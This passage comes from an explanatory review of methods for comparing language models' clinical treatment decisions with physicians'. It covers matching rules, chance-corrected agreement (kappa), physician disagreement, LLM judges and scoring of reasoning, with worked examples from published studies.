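The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. For a simplified example using only the first two, suppose the 78-year-old leans against the anticoagulant. Starting the drug promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, and withholding it does the reverse, so Δ_B is 2 and Δ_A is −2. For a decision-maker with a weight of 0.8 on beneficence and 0.3 on autonomy, the log-odds of starting the drug are 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 1, which means starting it about 73% of the time. With the weights swapped, the decision-maker would start it about 27% of the time. The researchers infer the weights from the choices, then convert them into shares that add up to 100%.

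As a panel, the physicians gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range around the panel's that included 95% of individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. When Chandak and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it gave autonomy 12%, about twice GPT-5.2's share, and its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 cases. Its priorities were just within the physicians' range. A profile therefore describes one version of a model and may not apply to the next.

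The estimates also depend on the reviewers' labels. When eight physicians relabelled the cases, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new labels, the highest-ranked value stayed the same for six of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the panel changed much less. It is therefore safer to claim that a model is unusually far from these physicians than that it ranks beneficence above nonmaleficence.

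Chandak and colleagues also checked whether the models were responding to the content of the cases. In tests on three models, rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9% of answers on average, compared with 3% from rerunning the same text. Reversing what those sentences said, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. The models clearly responded to the reversals, but most answers stayed the same, which may be appropriate because one changed fact need not outweigh all the others. It would help to know how often physicians change their answers in response to the same reversals.

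Forcing a choice between two options makes answers easy to compare, but it leaves out much of management reasoning. By design, the cases exclude obvious compromises and make it hard to wait. The baby's case rules out a time-limited trial of treatment and a transfer, either of which real clinicians might prefer. Respondents can't ask the parents another question or call a colleague. The panel was also a convenience sample of unpaid volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so other physicians might have different priorities.

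### Six surgeons and forty shoulders

Physicians also disagree about more routine decisions. Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues (2025), in *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, invented 40 patients who had dislocated a shoulder for the first time. Six surgeons from the same unit of a Berlin hospital, three specialists and three trainees, chose among five treatments for each patient. All six agreed in only 15% of cases, and the three specialists agreed with one another in 32.5%.

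The matching rule greatly affected the measured agreement. When the researchers sorted the treatments into no operation, open surgery and keyhole surgery, the trainees as a group and the specialists as a group favoured the same type in 65% of cases.

Oudintsov and colleagues also gave the 40 cases to ChatGPT 3.5, a model that is now obsolete. The six surgeons were unanimous in only six cases, and ChatGPT gave their answer in five of them. Its rate of agreement with all six surgeons was only 12.5% because the other 34 cases, which had no unanimous answer to match, were included in the total.

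Six cases are far too few to show that ChatGPT reasoned well, and there is evidence that it didn't. The surgeons operated more often on younger patients, whereas ChatGPT's choices had no detectable relationship with age. It recommended surgery more often for patients who drank alcohol, although the researchers tested so many characteristics that this could be chance. It also gave the same answer in both sessions only 70% of the time. In this study, the relationship between ChatGPT's choices and the patients' characteristics was more informative than its rate of agreement with the surgeons.

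The surgeons' disagreement doesn't prove that all their choices were reasonable either. The researchers generated most of the patients' characteristics at random and then adjusted them, which may have left some odd combinations. Some differences may also have come from inexperience or habit. To find out, someone would have to ask the surgeons for their reasons and check those reasons.

### Scoring against more than one answer

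If a case has several good answers, researchers can accept more than one. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, measured how much difference this makes. Their test, BRIE, checks whether models can find information, such as a history of pancreatitis, in long patient records, but it does not test treatment decisions.

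Cahoon and colleagues used a language model to generate other interpretations of 100 of the questions, for instance by limiting a question to a certain period. Physicians then checked the resulting questions and answers. An interpretation counted as valid only if its answer also correctly addressed the original question. Of the 100 questions, 87 had at least one valid alternative.

The researchers then rescored the models' existing responses against whichever valid answer gave the highest score. Recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that the model also included, rose by 0.12, a relative improvement of 31%. Precision, the share of the model's facts that appear in the reference answer, rose by 0.14. The best and worst systems kept their ranks, but one configuration of the model Kimi moved from tenth to fourth on recall. A single reference answer can therefore make models look worse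 than they are and distort comparisons between them.

Part of the increase is automatic, because the original answer is still available and taking the best of several scores can never lower the result. Even a poor response has more chances to resemble an acceptable one. The physicians' checks limit this problem by excluding wrong answers. Models still left out relevant facts under the more generous scoring.

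Treatment plans are harder to handle this way because, unlike two true accounts of a patient's history, two acceptable plans can conflict. One physician might start the 78-year-old on an anticoagulant and another might withhold it. Researchers also cannot safely combine parts of different acceptable plans, so each reference plan has to be acceptable as a whole. Starting the drug with a tablet to protect his stomach may be reasonable, and so may withholding both, but starting the drug without the tablet is much harder to defend.

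There are other ways to give credit for more than one answer. In the script concordance test, an exam format for clinicians, the credit for an answer depends on how many members of an expert panel chose it. In NOHARM, a safety test for medical language models, specialists rate a range of possible actions for each case.

### Whether "reasonable people differ" can excuse any answer

A developer could try to explain away every mismatch by saying that reasonable physicians differ. If one sympathetic expert's approval were enough to make a plan reasonable, hardly any plan would fail. *The Bolam Test Lives On* notes a similar concern among critics of the *Bolam* test, that it replaces the court's opinion with that of the profession whose standards are in question.

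Researchers can ask clinicians to list the acceptable plans before seeing the model's plan, so that it doesn't influence their list. Expert witnesses usually can't do this, because they already know what the doctor did when they give their opinions. If the model proposes a plan that isn't on the list, independent clinicians can judge it alongside the recorded plan without knowing which is which. They should be free to add it to the list, since the first clinicians may have missed a good option.

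The clinicians should also have to state what kind of difference they see. If they call two plans equivalent, they should have grounds to expect similar results from both. If they attribute the difference to values, they should name the values and check them against what the patient said. If they attribute it to uncertain evidence, they should be able to identify what evidence is missing, as the experts in *McCulloch* could by citing the lack of trials. None of these explanations justifies a plan that includes a drug because the model overlooked an allergy in the notes, or one that omits a cheap precaution against a grave danger, even if some physicians omit it too.

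To discover that one model's departures were harmless and the other's dangerous, reviewers of models A and B would have to read only the 60 mismatched plans, not all 200. They would still miss mistakes that a model shared with the recorded plan, so they should also read a sample of the matches.

Some problems show up only across many cases. A surgeon could defend many of ChatGPT 3.5's shoulder plans individually, but the plans took no account of age, which is much harder to defend. One extra blood test is easy to justify, but the AI systems in the *NEJM AI* study routinely added tests the physician had not ordered. When most of a model's differences from physicians' plans go in the same direction, researchers need to find out whether these differences help patients, even if each one is defensible.

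## How agreement is turned into a score

Two treatment plans are almost never identical, so researchers need a *matching rule* for how alike the plans must be to count as a match. They can then report a score, such as a model matching the recorded plan in 70 of 100 cases. Premise 3 is that this score reflects agreement on the decisions that matter. Whether it does depends on the matching rule, how often physicians choose the most common treatment, and how much they agree with one another.

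### One plan under several matching rules

Take a fictional woman with cancer of the pancreas. The tumour has not spread, but it touches a major blood vessel, which makes it hard to remove completely. Her tumour board recommends four months of FOLFIRINOX, a demanding combination of chemotherapy drugs, at a reduced dose because she is frail, and then surgery if the tumour hasn't grown. A model might propose any of these plans:

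| Model's plan | Same type of first treatment? | Same drugs? | Same drugs, dose and order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLFIRINOX at full dose, then surgery | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gemcitabine (a milder drug), no surgery | Yes | No | No |
| Surgery, then FOLFIRINOX at a reduced dose | No | Yes | No |

A researcher who compares only the type of first treatment would accept the plan that omits surgery, the patient's only realistic chance of a cure, and reject the plan that contains everything the board wanted in a different order. The full dose could seriously harm a frail patient, but it affects the score only under the strictest rule. But that rule would also reject a plan whose dose differed trivially from the board's.

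Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team*, defined agreement very broadly. They gave ChatGPT-5.2 summaries of 125 patients with pancreatic cancer whom specialists at a Chinese hospital had discussed. They counted the model's plan as agreeing with the specialists' if both fell into the same one of five categories of initial management, regardless of drugs, doses or the order of treatments. The plans agreed in 119 cases, or 95.2%.

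Liu and colleagues describe the 95.2% as an upper bound, because at this level the stage of the cancer largely determines the treatment. The model matched the specialists for all 22 patients whose cancer had spread and all 38 whose tumours were borderline removable. The six mismatches came from the other two groups and seemed to involve different views of the patients' other illnesses and the risks of surgery. Liu and colleagues did not check whether a simple flowchart would have done as well as the model, as one did on the summaries of the Berlin heart patients.

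The choice of patients may also have raised the score. The specialists had discussed 269 patients, but the score covers only the 125 with complete enough information. If the model had matched the specialists for only half of the other 144, its overall agreement would have been 71%.

Broad categories can also hide differences between systems. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, had a small language model assign lung cancer patients to one of nine scenarios from treatment guidelines. They inferred the correct scenario from the treating clinician's plan. When the model reasoned step by step, it chose the correct scenario for 58.3% of patients, while a fixed set of rules applied to the same information did so for 79.9%. When only the broader group of scenarios had to match, both scored 94.2%. Adding nine worked examples to the model's instructions cut its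 exact agreement to 35.4%, but its agreement on the broader groups was still 93.3%.

Some researchers use a scale with three tiers. For *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026), two senior members of a Turkish hospital's tumour board rated models' plans for 300 patients. A plan was fully concordant if it had the same treatment and overall aim as the board's. It was partially concordant if it was clinically acceptable but differed in order, intensity or scope, and discordant if it conflicted with the board's decision or was clinically inappropriate. The researchers also compared the plans using six treatment categories, so the same plans can produce three different scores:

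| What counts as a match | Gemini 2.5 | MedGemma | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully concordant | 81.7% | 57.0% | 24.7 points |
| Same treatment category | 85.0% | 70.3% | 14.7 points |
| Fully or partially concordant | 89.3% | 78.3% | 11.0 points |

Gemini comes out ahead each time, but its lead more than doubles between the most lenient rule and the strictest. (Gemini also had treatment guidelines in its prompt and MedGemma didn't, so the lead may not reflect the models alone.)

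Under this scale, a defensible plan that conflicts with the board's can get the same "discordant" label as a dangerous one. To address this, Farzaliyeva and colleagues also had the reviewers rate safety. When they ran MedGemma at a setting that makes its answers more varied, full concordance rose from 57.0% to 62.3%, but the number of harmful plans also rose, from 37 to 44. The increase in harmful plans could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the plans became safer as agreement improved.

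Researchers can also ask for graded opinions instead of a verdict. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists rated how far they agreed that each model's plan matched a Bosnian tumour board's, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"). The differences between the top two models were so small that their order depended on how the ratings were summarised. ChatGPT-5 Thinking had the highest average, 3.30 to ChatGPT-4o's 3.26, but ChatGPT-4o had a larger share of ratings of 3 or 4, 94.4% to 93.5%.

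### A language model as the judge

To save physicians' time, some researchers ask another language model to decide whether two plans match. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 40 written consultations from Stanford, in which a specialist had used the patient's notes to answer another doctor's question. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. Three physicians judged whether each GPT-4.1 answer agreed with the specialist's, and by majority vote 20 of the 40 did.

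One automatic method used a model to split each answer into claims, about 25 on average, and look for each one in the specialist's reply. It found that the reply supported 41% of the claims and did not address 49%. The method's verdicts agreed only moderately with the physicians' majority verdicts, with a kappa of 0.40. The physicians explained that they usually based their verdicts on one or two claims, such as whether to start a new drug, whereas the method gave every claim the same weight.

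Asking a model for a single overall verdict worked better. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1, reached a kappa of 0.75 with the physicians' majority. Wu and colleagues compare this with each physician's agreement with the majority, which ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. But each physician's vote helped form the majority, which raises those figures. In a fairer comparison between individuals, pairs of physicians had kappas of 0.34 to 0.59, and DeepSeek-R1 had kappas of 0.55 to 0.65 with the same three physicians. The model therefore judged matches about as a fourth physician might, although 40 cases is a small sample. The physicians' low agreement is also a problem, because a study's score can depend on who does the matching.

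Language models also have biases as judges. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that the models tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. Kim and colleagues later found no bias towards length. Using the same model to write and judge the plans still risks inflating the score.

### When one treatment is usually the answer

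As with the Berlin heart patients, a program can score well by always giving the most common answer, even under a sensible matching rule. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a South Korean tumour board that treats cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. The models chose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, monitoring and further tests for 107 patients. The board chose chemotherapy for 77 of them, surgery for 25 and something else for five.

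Jo and colleagues gave each case to each of four models four times. A program that ignored the case and always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board in 72.0% of cases. On the first attempt, the models matched it in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases, and the best, GPT-4o, did so for one more patient than the program would have. Averaged over the four attempts, agreement ranged from 59.3% to 72.4%, and three of the four models did worse than the program.

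Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the model and the board each kept their overall mix of treatments but assigned them to patients independently. p_e equals the model's share of each treatment times the board's share, summed over all treatments. For the one-word program, that is 100% × 72% for chemotherapy and zero for everything else. Observed and expected agreement are both 72%, so kappa is 0.

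GPT-4o's answers were more varied, and its published kappa of 0.434 implies chance agreement of only about 52%. GPT-4o therefore made some use of the patients' details, even though its raw score was almost the same as the one-word program's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of 0.115 on its first answers. All four models were worse at identifying patients for surgery than for chemotherapy, which matters because a wrong decision about surgery can take away a patient's chance of a cure.

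In the colorectal study, by contrast, the agreement expected by chance was only 28%. The most common treatment, chemotherapy before or after surgery, accounted for 42% of the board's decisions. Gemini's 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.79, which is much stronger evidence that it used the patients' details. But Gemini did much worse when the board recommended surgery or a similar procedure. It agreed for three of those nine patients and recommended palliative chemotherapy for the other six. In the melanoma study, the board recommended surgery alone for 67.6% of patients, so there too a program could match most of the board's decisions by always recommending the same treatment.

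One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a model gives the board's answer for 90% of the patients the board sends for chemotherapy and 90% of those it sends for surgery. If the board splits patients equally between the two, the model's kappa is 0.80. If the board sends 90% for chemotherapy, the same model's kappa is 0.59. Kappas from different hospitals are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also publish the number of patients in each category.

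Researchers also have to decide which of a model's answers to score. When Jo and colleagues used each model's most frequent answer instead of its first and left out ties, Claude Sonnet 4.5's agreement rose from 48.6% to 66.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-4o at the top. A doctor who asks only once gets the equivalent of a first answer, so the lower figure may be closer to what happens in practice.

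In 17 cases, all four models' first answers differed from the board's decision. This was more common when the board had recorded low confidence in its conclusion, although only seven cases fell into that group. One would expect this pattern if the board's decision could easily have gone the other way.

### How a model can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other

A short calculation shows how much physicians' disagreement limits a model's score. Suppose that, for patients like the 78-year-old, a proportion p of physicians would start the anticoagulant and the rest would withhold it. If two physicians see such a patient independently, both start the drug with probability p², and both withhold it with probability (1 − p)². The probability that they agree is therefore

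p² + (1 − p)²

If a fraction p of physicians would start the drug, a model that always starts it agrees with a randomly chosen physician with probability p, and one that always withholds it agrees with probability 1 − p. Always picking the more popular option maximizes agreement, at max(p, 1 − p).

| How physicians split | Two physicians agree | Model that always picks the majority option agrees |
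|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 50.5% | 55% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 70% |
| 75–25 | 62.5% | 75% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 90% |

When physicians are divided but not evenly split, a model that always picks the majority option agrees with them more often than they agree with each other. If p is the share of physicians who choose the majority option, the difference is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75–25. Consistently choosing the more popular option is enough to gain this advantage, even if the model's judgement is no better than the physicians'. Most models were consistent on VALUEPRISM's dilemmas, giving nearly the same answer every time. A model that reproduced the physicians' 70–30 split at random would agree with them only 58% of the time.

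Kappa doesn't remove the advantage of a model that always picks the majority's choice. Suppose physicians favour starting a drug by 70 to 30 in half of the cases and favour withholding it by 70 to 30 in the other half. The agreement expected by chance is then 50%. Two physicians have a kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model has a kappa of 0.40 with a physician.

A model that agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other has therefore not been shown to be better than they are. If physicians are right more often than not and make their mistakes independently, the majority's choice will be right more often than a typical physician's, so a model that reliably picks it will be too. But the agreement rate would be the same if the majority shared a mistake, or if the choice depended on the patient's values and the most popular option didn't suit this patient.

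The calculation is more useful for finding the highest agreement a model can expect on a set of cases. This ceiling is the average of max(p, 1 − p) across the cases, where p is the share of physicians who would choose one of two options. If physicians split 70–30 on every case, the ceiling is 70%, and a model that scored 85% on a large sample would probably have found clues to what the treating physician did. To estimate the ceiling, researchers need several physicians' independent decisions on each case. The tumour board studies have only one decision per patient, so readers can't tell whether 70% agreement was close to the ceiling or far below it.

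### Partial credit when experts disagree

Medical educators designed the script concordance test for questions on which experts disagree. The examinee reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, investigation or treatment, then learns a new fact and rates, on a scale from −2 to +2, how it affects that option. *Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for teachers, gives the example of a 74-year-old woman on aspirin who has had a brief episode of slurred speech. The examinee is thinking of replacing the aspirin with clopidogrel, then learns that the patient once had a peptic ulcer.

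A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions. The credit for an answer is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten experts are thinking of starting an anticoagulant for the 78-year-old and then learn about his stomach bleed:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
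| Credit | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |

An examinee who answers −1 gets full credit (5 ÷ 5), and one who answers −2 gets 0.4 (2 ÷ 5). Lubarsky and colleagues justify the partial credit by arguing that experienced clinicians interpret the same facts differently within an acceptable range. They also warn that the test covers only one step of clinical reasoning. The examinee interprets supplied information but doesn't have to think of the options or decide what to ask the patient.

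Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, concluded that nobody should score the test this way. They argued that the scoring is logically inconsistent. In the example, an answer of +1 means that a recent bleed makes the anticoagulant a better idea. That answer earns some credit even though seven of the ten experts believe the opposite. Lineberry and colleagues also objected that studies of the test's reliability had generally ignored whether another panel, or the same panel on another day, would have set different answers.

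Their most striking objection was that the scoring rewards answers near the middle of the scale. An examinee who sees that the bleed counts against the drug but answers −2 gets 0.4, the same as one who answers 0 because he thinks the bleed makes no difference. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one test, which had a panel of only eight experts, and found that someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took it. On some tests with larger panels, answering 0 throughout would have produced a below-average score, though still one much better than random guessing.

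The test's developers defended it in *Scoring the Script Concordance Test: not a black and white issue* (Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin, 2013). In their favor, *Construct validity of script concordance testing* reports that scores rise with clinical experience. Scores would be expected to rise if the test measures a skill that doctors acquire in practice, but they may also rise because experienced doctors share more habits with the panel. The critics replied in *Script concordance tests* (Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage, 2014) that strong inferences about examinees require stronger evidence.

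The dispute matters for language models because researchers now use the format to test them. McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 questions from ten datasets and published the work as a preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, and then in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Models did considerably worse on these questions than on multiple-choice exams. They often did worse than senior residents, doctors in the later years of specialist training, and AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. According to ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy also concluded that models give too much weight to trivial details.

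If overconfidence means choosing −2 or +2 too readily, some of the lost marks may be due to the scoring that Lineberry and colleagues criticised. A model that gets the direction right can still lose most of the credit because its answer is too strong. But treating a trivial detail as important is a mistake under any sensible scoring. Researchers could separate the two problems by rescoring the answers for direction only, so that −1 and −2 count as the same answer.

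*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test built from the notes of real emergency patients. In each of its 194 cases, evidence arrives in stages, and the model rates how each new piece affects possible diagnoses. The questions are about diagnosis rather than treatment, but the scoring problem is the same. The researchers collected 2,555 physician annotations. Two emergency physicians answered each question independently and a third settled their disagreements, so the model is scored against a single answer instead of the panel's votes.

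To give credit for near misses, Mehandru and colleagues used a weighted form of kappa:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), where w_ij = |i − j| / 4

O_ij is the number of times the physicians answered i and the model answered j, and E_ij is the number expected by chance. The weight w_ij increases the penalty for larger disagreements. If the physicians answered +2, a model that answers +1 receives a quarter of the penalty for answering −2. Unlike the script concordance test's scoring, this method always gives −2 more credit than 0 when the physicians' answer is −2, regardless of how the individual physicians voted.

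The eight models, all now about a year old or older, had weighted kappas between 0.54 and 0.69. The two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. Mehandru and colleagues wanted models to agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with each other. Meeting that standard would not have shown that the models were better, but falling short of it is more informative. When the two physicians ranked the possible diagnoses at the end of each case, their rankings had a correlation of 0.77, while the best model's correlation with the agreed ranking was 0.63. An agreed ranking should, if anything, be easier to match than one physician's, because it reduces the effect of individual quirks.

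The models improved a great deal when they also received the physicians' written reasons for their ratings. GPT-5.2 Thinking put the correct diagnosis first in 70% of cases without the reasons and in 86% with the reasons for the current stage. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty updating their assessments as evidence accumulates. But the reasons can reveal the answer, as when a physician writes that a blood clot in the lung is now the least likely diagnosis.

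They also describe a case in which GPT-5.2 Thinking reached the correct diagnosis after misjudging some of the evidence. A researcher who scored only the final diagnosis would have recorded complete agreement.

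## Whether matching considerations shows matching reasoning

A model can reach the physician's plan for reasons the physician would reject. Premise 4 is that the same plan, or the same listed considerations, means the same reasoning. Suppose the 78-year-old's doctor withholds the anticoagulant because of his recent stomach bleed and his fear of another one. A model's answer could compare with the doctor's in four ways:

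| | Same considerations | Different considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Same plan | Withholds the drug because of the bleed and his wishes | Withholds the drug only because he keeps falling |
| Different plan | Discusses the bleed and his wishes, judges a stroke the greater danger, and recommends the drug with a tablet to protect his stomach | Recommends the drug because his stroke score is three, and overlooks the bleed |

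A researcher who scores only the plan gives full marks to both answers in the top row and none to either answer in the bottom row. A good reason for withholding the drug then scores the same as one that NICE's guideline excludes, and a considered disagreement scores the same as an oversight. The answer that considers only falls also outscores the one that gives the bleed serious weight but still recommends the drug.

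Right answers with faulty explanations are fairly common, at least in small models. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, trained a small model on clinical guidelines, then gave it 300 cases with the relevant guideline passages and asked what to do. It recommended the right action in 68.3% of cases. Two language models then judged whether its explanation identified the decisive facts and applied the right rule to reach that action. One accepted 58.9% of the answers and the other 60.1%, so roughly one in eight correct recommendations had a faulty explanation. (One of the two judges had also written the answer key.)

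### Counting the reasons a model recovers

Some researchers therefore score the considerations as well as the answer. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the clinician's stated reasons from a note or published case report and turn them into a list.
2. Give the model the facts of the case and ask it to explain its answer.
3. Check which of the clinician's reasons appear in the model's explanation.
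4. Split the explanation into steps and check how many of them are sound.

Step 3 measures recall, the share of the clinician's reasons that the model mentions. Step 4 measures something close to precision, the share of the model's own reasoning steps that are sound.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, used the first three steps to test diagnosis. They started with 98,994 published case reports and kept those that discussed alternative diagnoses. A language model turned each report into a description of the case, a list of the clinicians' reasons and a final diagnosis. Filtering left 14,489 cases, and the researchers used 897 of the most clearly reasoned ones as a test. If R is the set of reasons in a report and T the set in the model's explanation, recall for that case is

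|R ∩ T| / |R|

and a model's score is its average recall over all the cases. Another language model decided which reasons matched, and a physician who checked 89 of its decisions agreed with 84.

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall, at 64.2%. It reached the right diagnosis at least once in ten attempts in 48.0% of cases. OpenAI's o3 did so in 64.5% of cases, but the researchers couldn't measure its recall because its full reasoning is hidden from users. When a model had at least one correct attempt at a case, they scored the reasoning from a correct attempt, which probably raised the recall figures.

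Recall can miss errors in a model's reasoning, as one of their examples shows. A patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body, had a liver transplant and later became psychotic. The clinicians ruled out copper build-up, the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and other illnesses or drug use, and diagnosed schizophrenia. A small Llama model mentioned one of these three reasons and got the diagnosis wrong. After training on other case reports, it mentioned all three, for a recall of 100%, and got the diagnosis right. But it also wrote that the patient could not be rejecting the liver because of missed medication, since the level of tacrolimus in the blood was low. That is backwards, because one would expect a low level in someone who had been missing doses.

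Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, added the fourth step with MedR-Bench, the set of 1,453 diagnosis and treatment cases mentioned earlier. They used only case reports published after July 2024, to reduce the chance that models had seen them in training. In the treatment cases, the model receives everything known about the patient, including the diagnosis, and proposes a plan with reasons.

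GPT-4o then splits the explanation into steps and discards any that merely repeat the case, repeat an earlier step or have no bearing on the decision. It searches the web for evidence on each remaining step and judges whether the step is correct. Finally, it looks for each of the clinicians' reasons in the explanation. The treatment results were:

| Model | Plan matched | Clinicians' reasons recovered | Model's steps judged correct |
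|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M1 | 30.7% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.5% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| o3-mini | 27.0% | 70.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 25.7% | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-QwQ | 20.9% | 77.7% | 94.4% |

All of these models, which are now old, recovered most of the clinicians' reasons but matched fewer than a third of their plans. Even if Gemini recovered every reason in the cases where its plan matched, it must have recovered about two-thirds of them, on average, in the cases where its plan differed. Models therefore often raised largely the same considerations as the clinicians but proposed a different plan. Some of those plans were probably reasonable, because each case had only one reference plan. GPT-4o also made mistakes when judging whether plans matched, and was right in 84% of the cases that people checked.

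### Long lists and different weights

The two models that recovered the most of the clinicians' reasons in MedR-Bench matched the fewest treatment plans. With only five models, this could be chance, but the way recall is measured could also explain it. Recall counts the clinician's reasons that a model mentions and ignores everything else it writes, so a model can raise its recall by writing more. Qwen-QwQ had the highest recall and was also the wordiest, and about 15% of its steps added nothing.

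DeepSeek-R1 allows a more controlled comparison because it writes out its thinking before giving a shorter explanation with its answer. The explanations contained 68.1% of the clinicians' reasons, and the thinking contained 80.5%. The model, patients and plans were the same, so the 12-point difference comes only from which text the researchers scored.

Wu and colleagues also found that models with longer reasoning had higher recall, with a correlation of 0.79. They chose not to score precision because case reports don't list every valid reason, so an extra reason isn't necessarily wrong. That is fair, but it means the scoring doesn't penalize long lists. Recall still reflects more than length, since models with higher recall also tended to diagnose more accurately, with a correlation of 0.71.

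That relationship did not hold in a more recent comparison. Shen and colleagues found that their small model recovered more of the clinicians' reasons in MedCaseReasoning than GPT-5 did (62.8% against 50.8%) but diagnosed fewer cases correctly (41.4% against 55.0%). Two physicians also compared the models' explanations for 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, and judged the small model's more complete in 36 of 40 comparisons, although the way the researchers selected the cases favoured it. Shen and colleagues tested some newer models on diagnosis alone. DeepSeek-V4 got 52.5% of the cases right, but without a recall score it is unclear whether its reasons had become more like the clinicians'.

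Recall also usually gives every reason the same weight. If the 78-year-old's doctor lists his age, blood pressure, falls and stomach bleed, a model's answer that includes everything except the bleed scores 75%. A high score can therefore hide the omission of important reasons, as in a study by Ismail and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues describe. Clinicians wrote 184 criteria for five difficult scenarios and weighted them by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those essential for safety.

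Even a complete list of the right considerations doesn't show how a model weighed them. *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives the example of a 22-year-old man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash. A physician explains that repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests hereditary angioedema, a shortage of a protein that controls swelling. The physician therefore prefers plasma, which supplies the protein, to epinephrine, the standard treatment for a severe allergic reaction. A Llama model from 2024 discusses both treatments and mentions that plasma can replace the missing protein in hereditary cases, but it ranks epinephrine first. Its explanation still includes most of the treatments and mechanisms in the physician's.

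Even when everyone has the facts right, people can weigh the considerations differently, as the two decision-makers in the VALUEPRISM example did with the 78-year-old's medical interests and his wishes. Researchers can estimate these weights by checking which facts predict choices across many patients, as Oudintsov and colleagues did for dislocated shoulders. Others have used a similar method to compare models with physicians on liver cancer.

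### Right diagnoses after poor differentials

Penalizing wrong items removes the advantage of long lists. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They counted an answer as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. They presented 29 teaching cases to 21 models in stages. The models first chose the conditions that could explain the symptoms (the *differential diagnosis*), then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and management.

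*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, Mass General Brigham's press release about the study, reports that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. On differential diagnosis, their failure rates often exceeded 80%, a weakness that scoring only the final diagnosis would have missed. The press release claims failure rates above 80% for every model, which goes further than the article.

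The 80% failure rate is less bad than it sounds, because one missing or extra condition makes the whole answer a failure. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. On a less strict measure, the models scored only about 8 percentage points lower on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests. The researchers did not have physicians answer the same questions, so it is hard to know what failure rate to expect from a competent doctor.

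Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning modes off, which may have lowered the scores of models that do better when they work through a problem first. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher overall, at 0.76 out of 1 versus 0.67 for the rest. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, are now about a year old.

Rao and colleagues believe that models settle too early on a single diagnosis, whereas physicians keep several possibilities open. This is plausible, but failing the differential question doesn't show it, because a model fails whether it lists one condition or five of the six possible. The models also received the later test results regardless of how they did on the differential, and those results may have made the final diagnosis fairly obvious. A model could therefore get the final diagnosis right without having handled the earlier uncertainty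 well, and a poor differential doesn't show that it reached that diagnosis by bad reasoning.

### Reasons written after the decision

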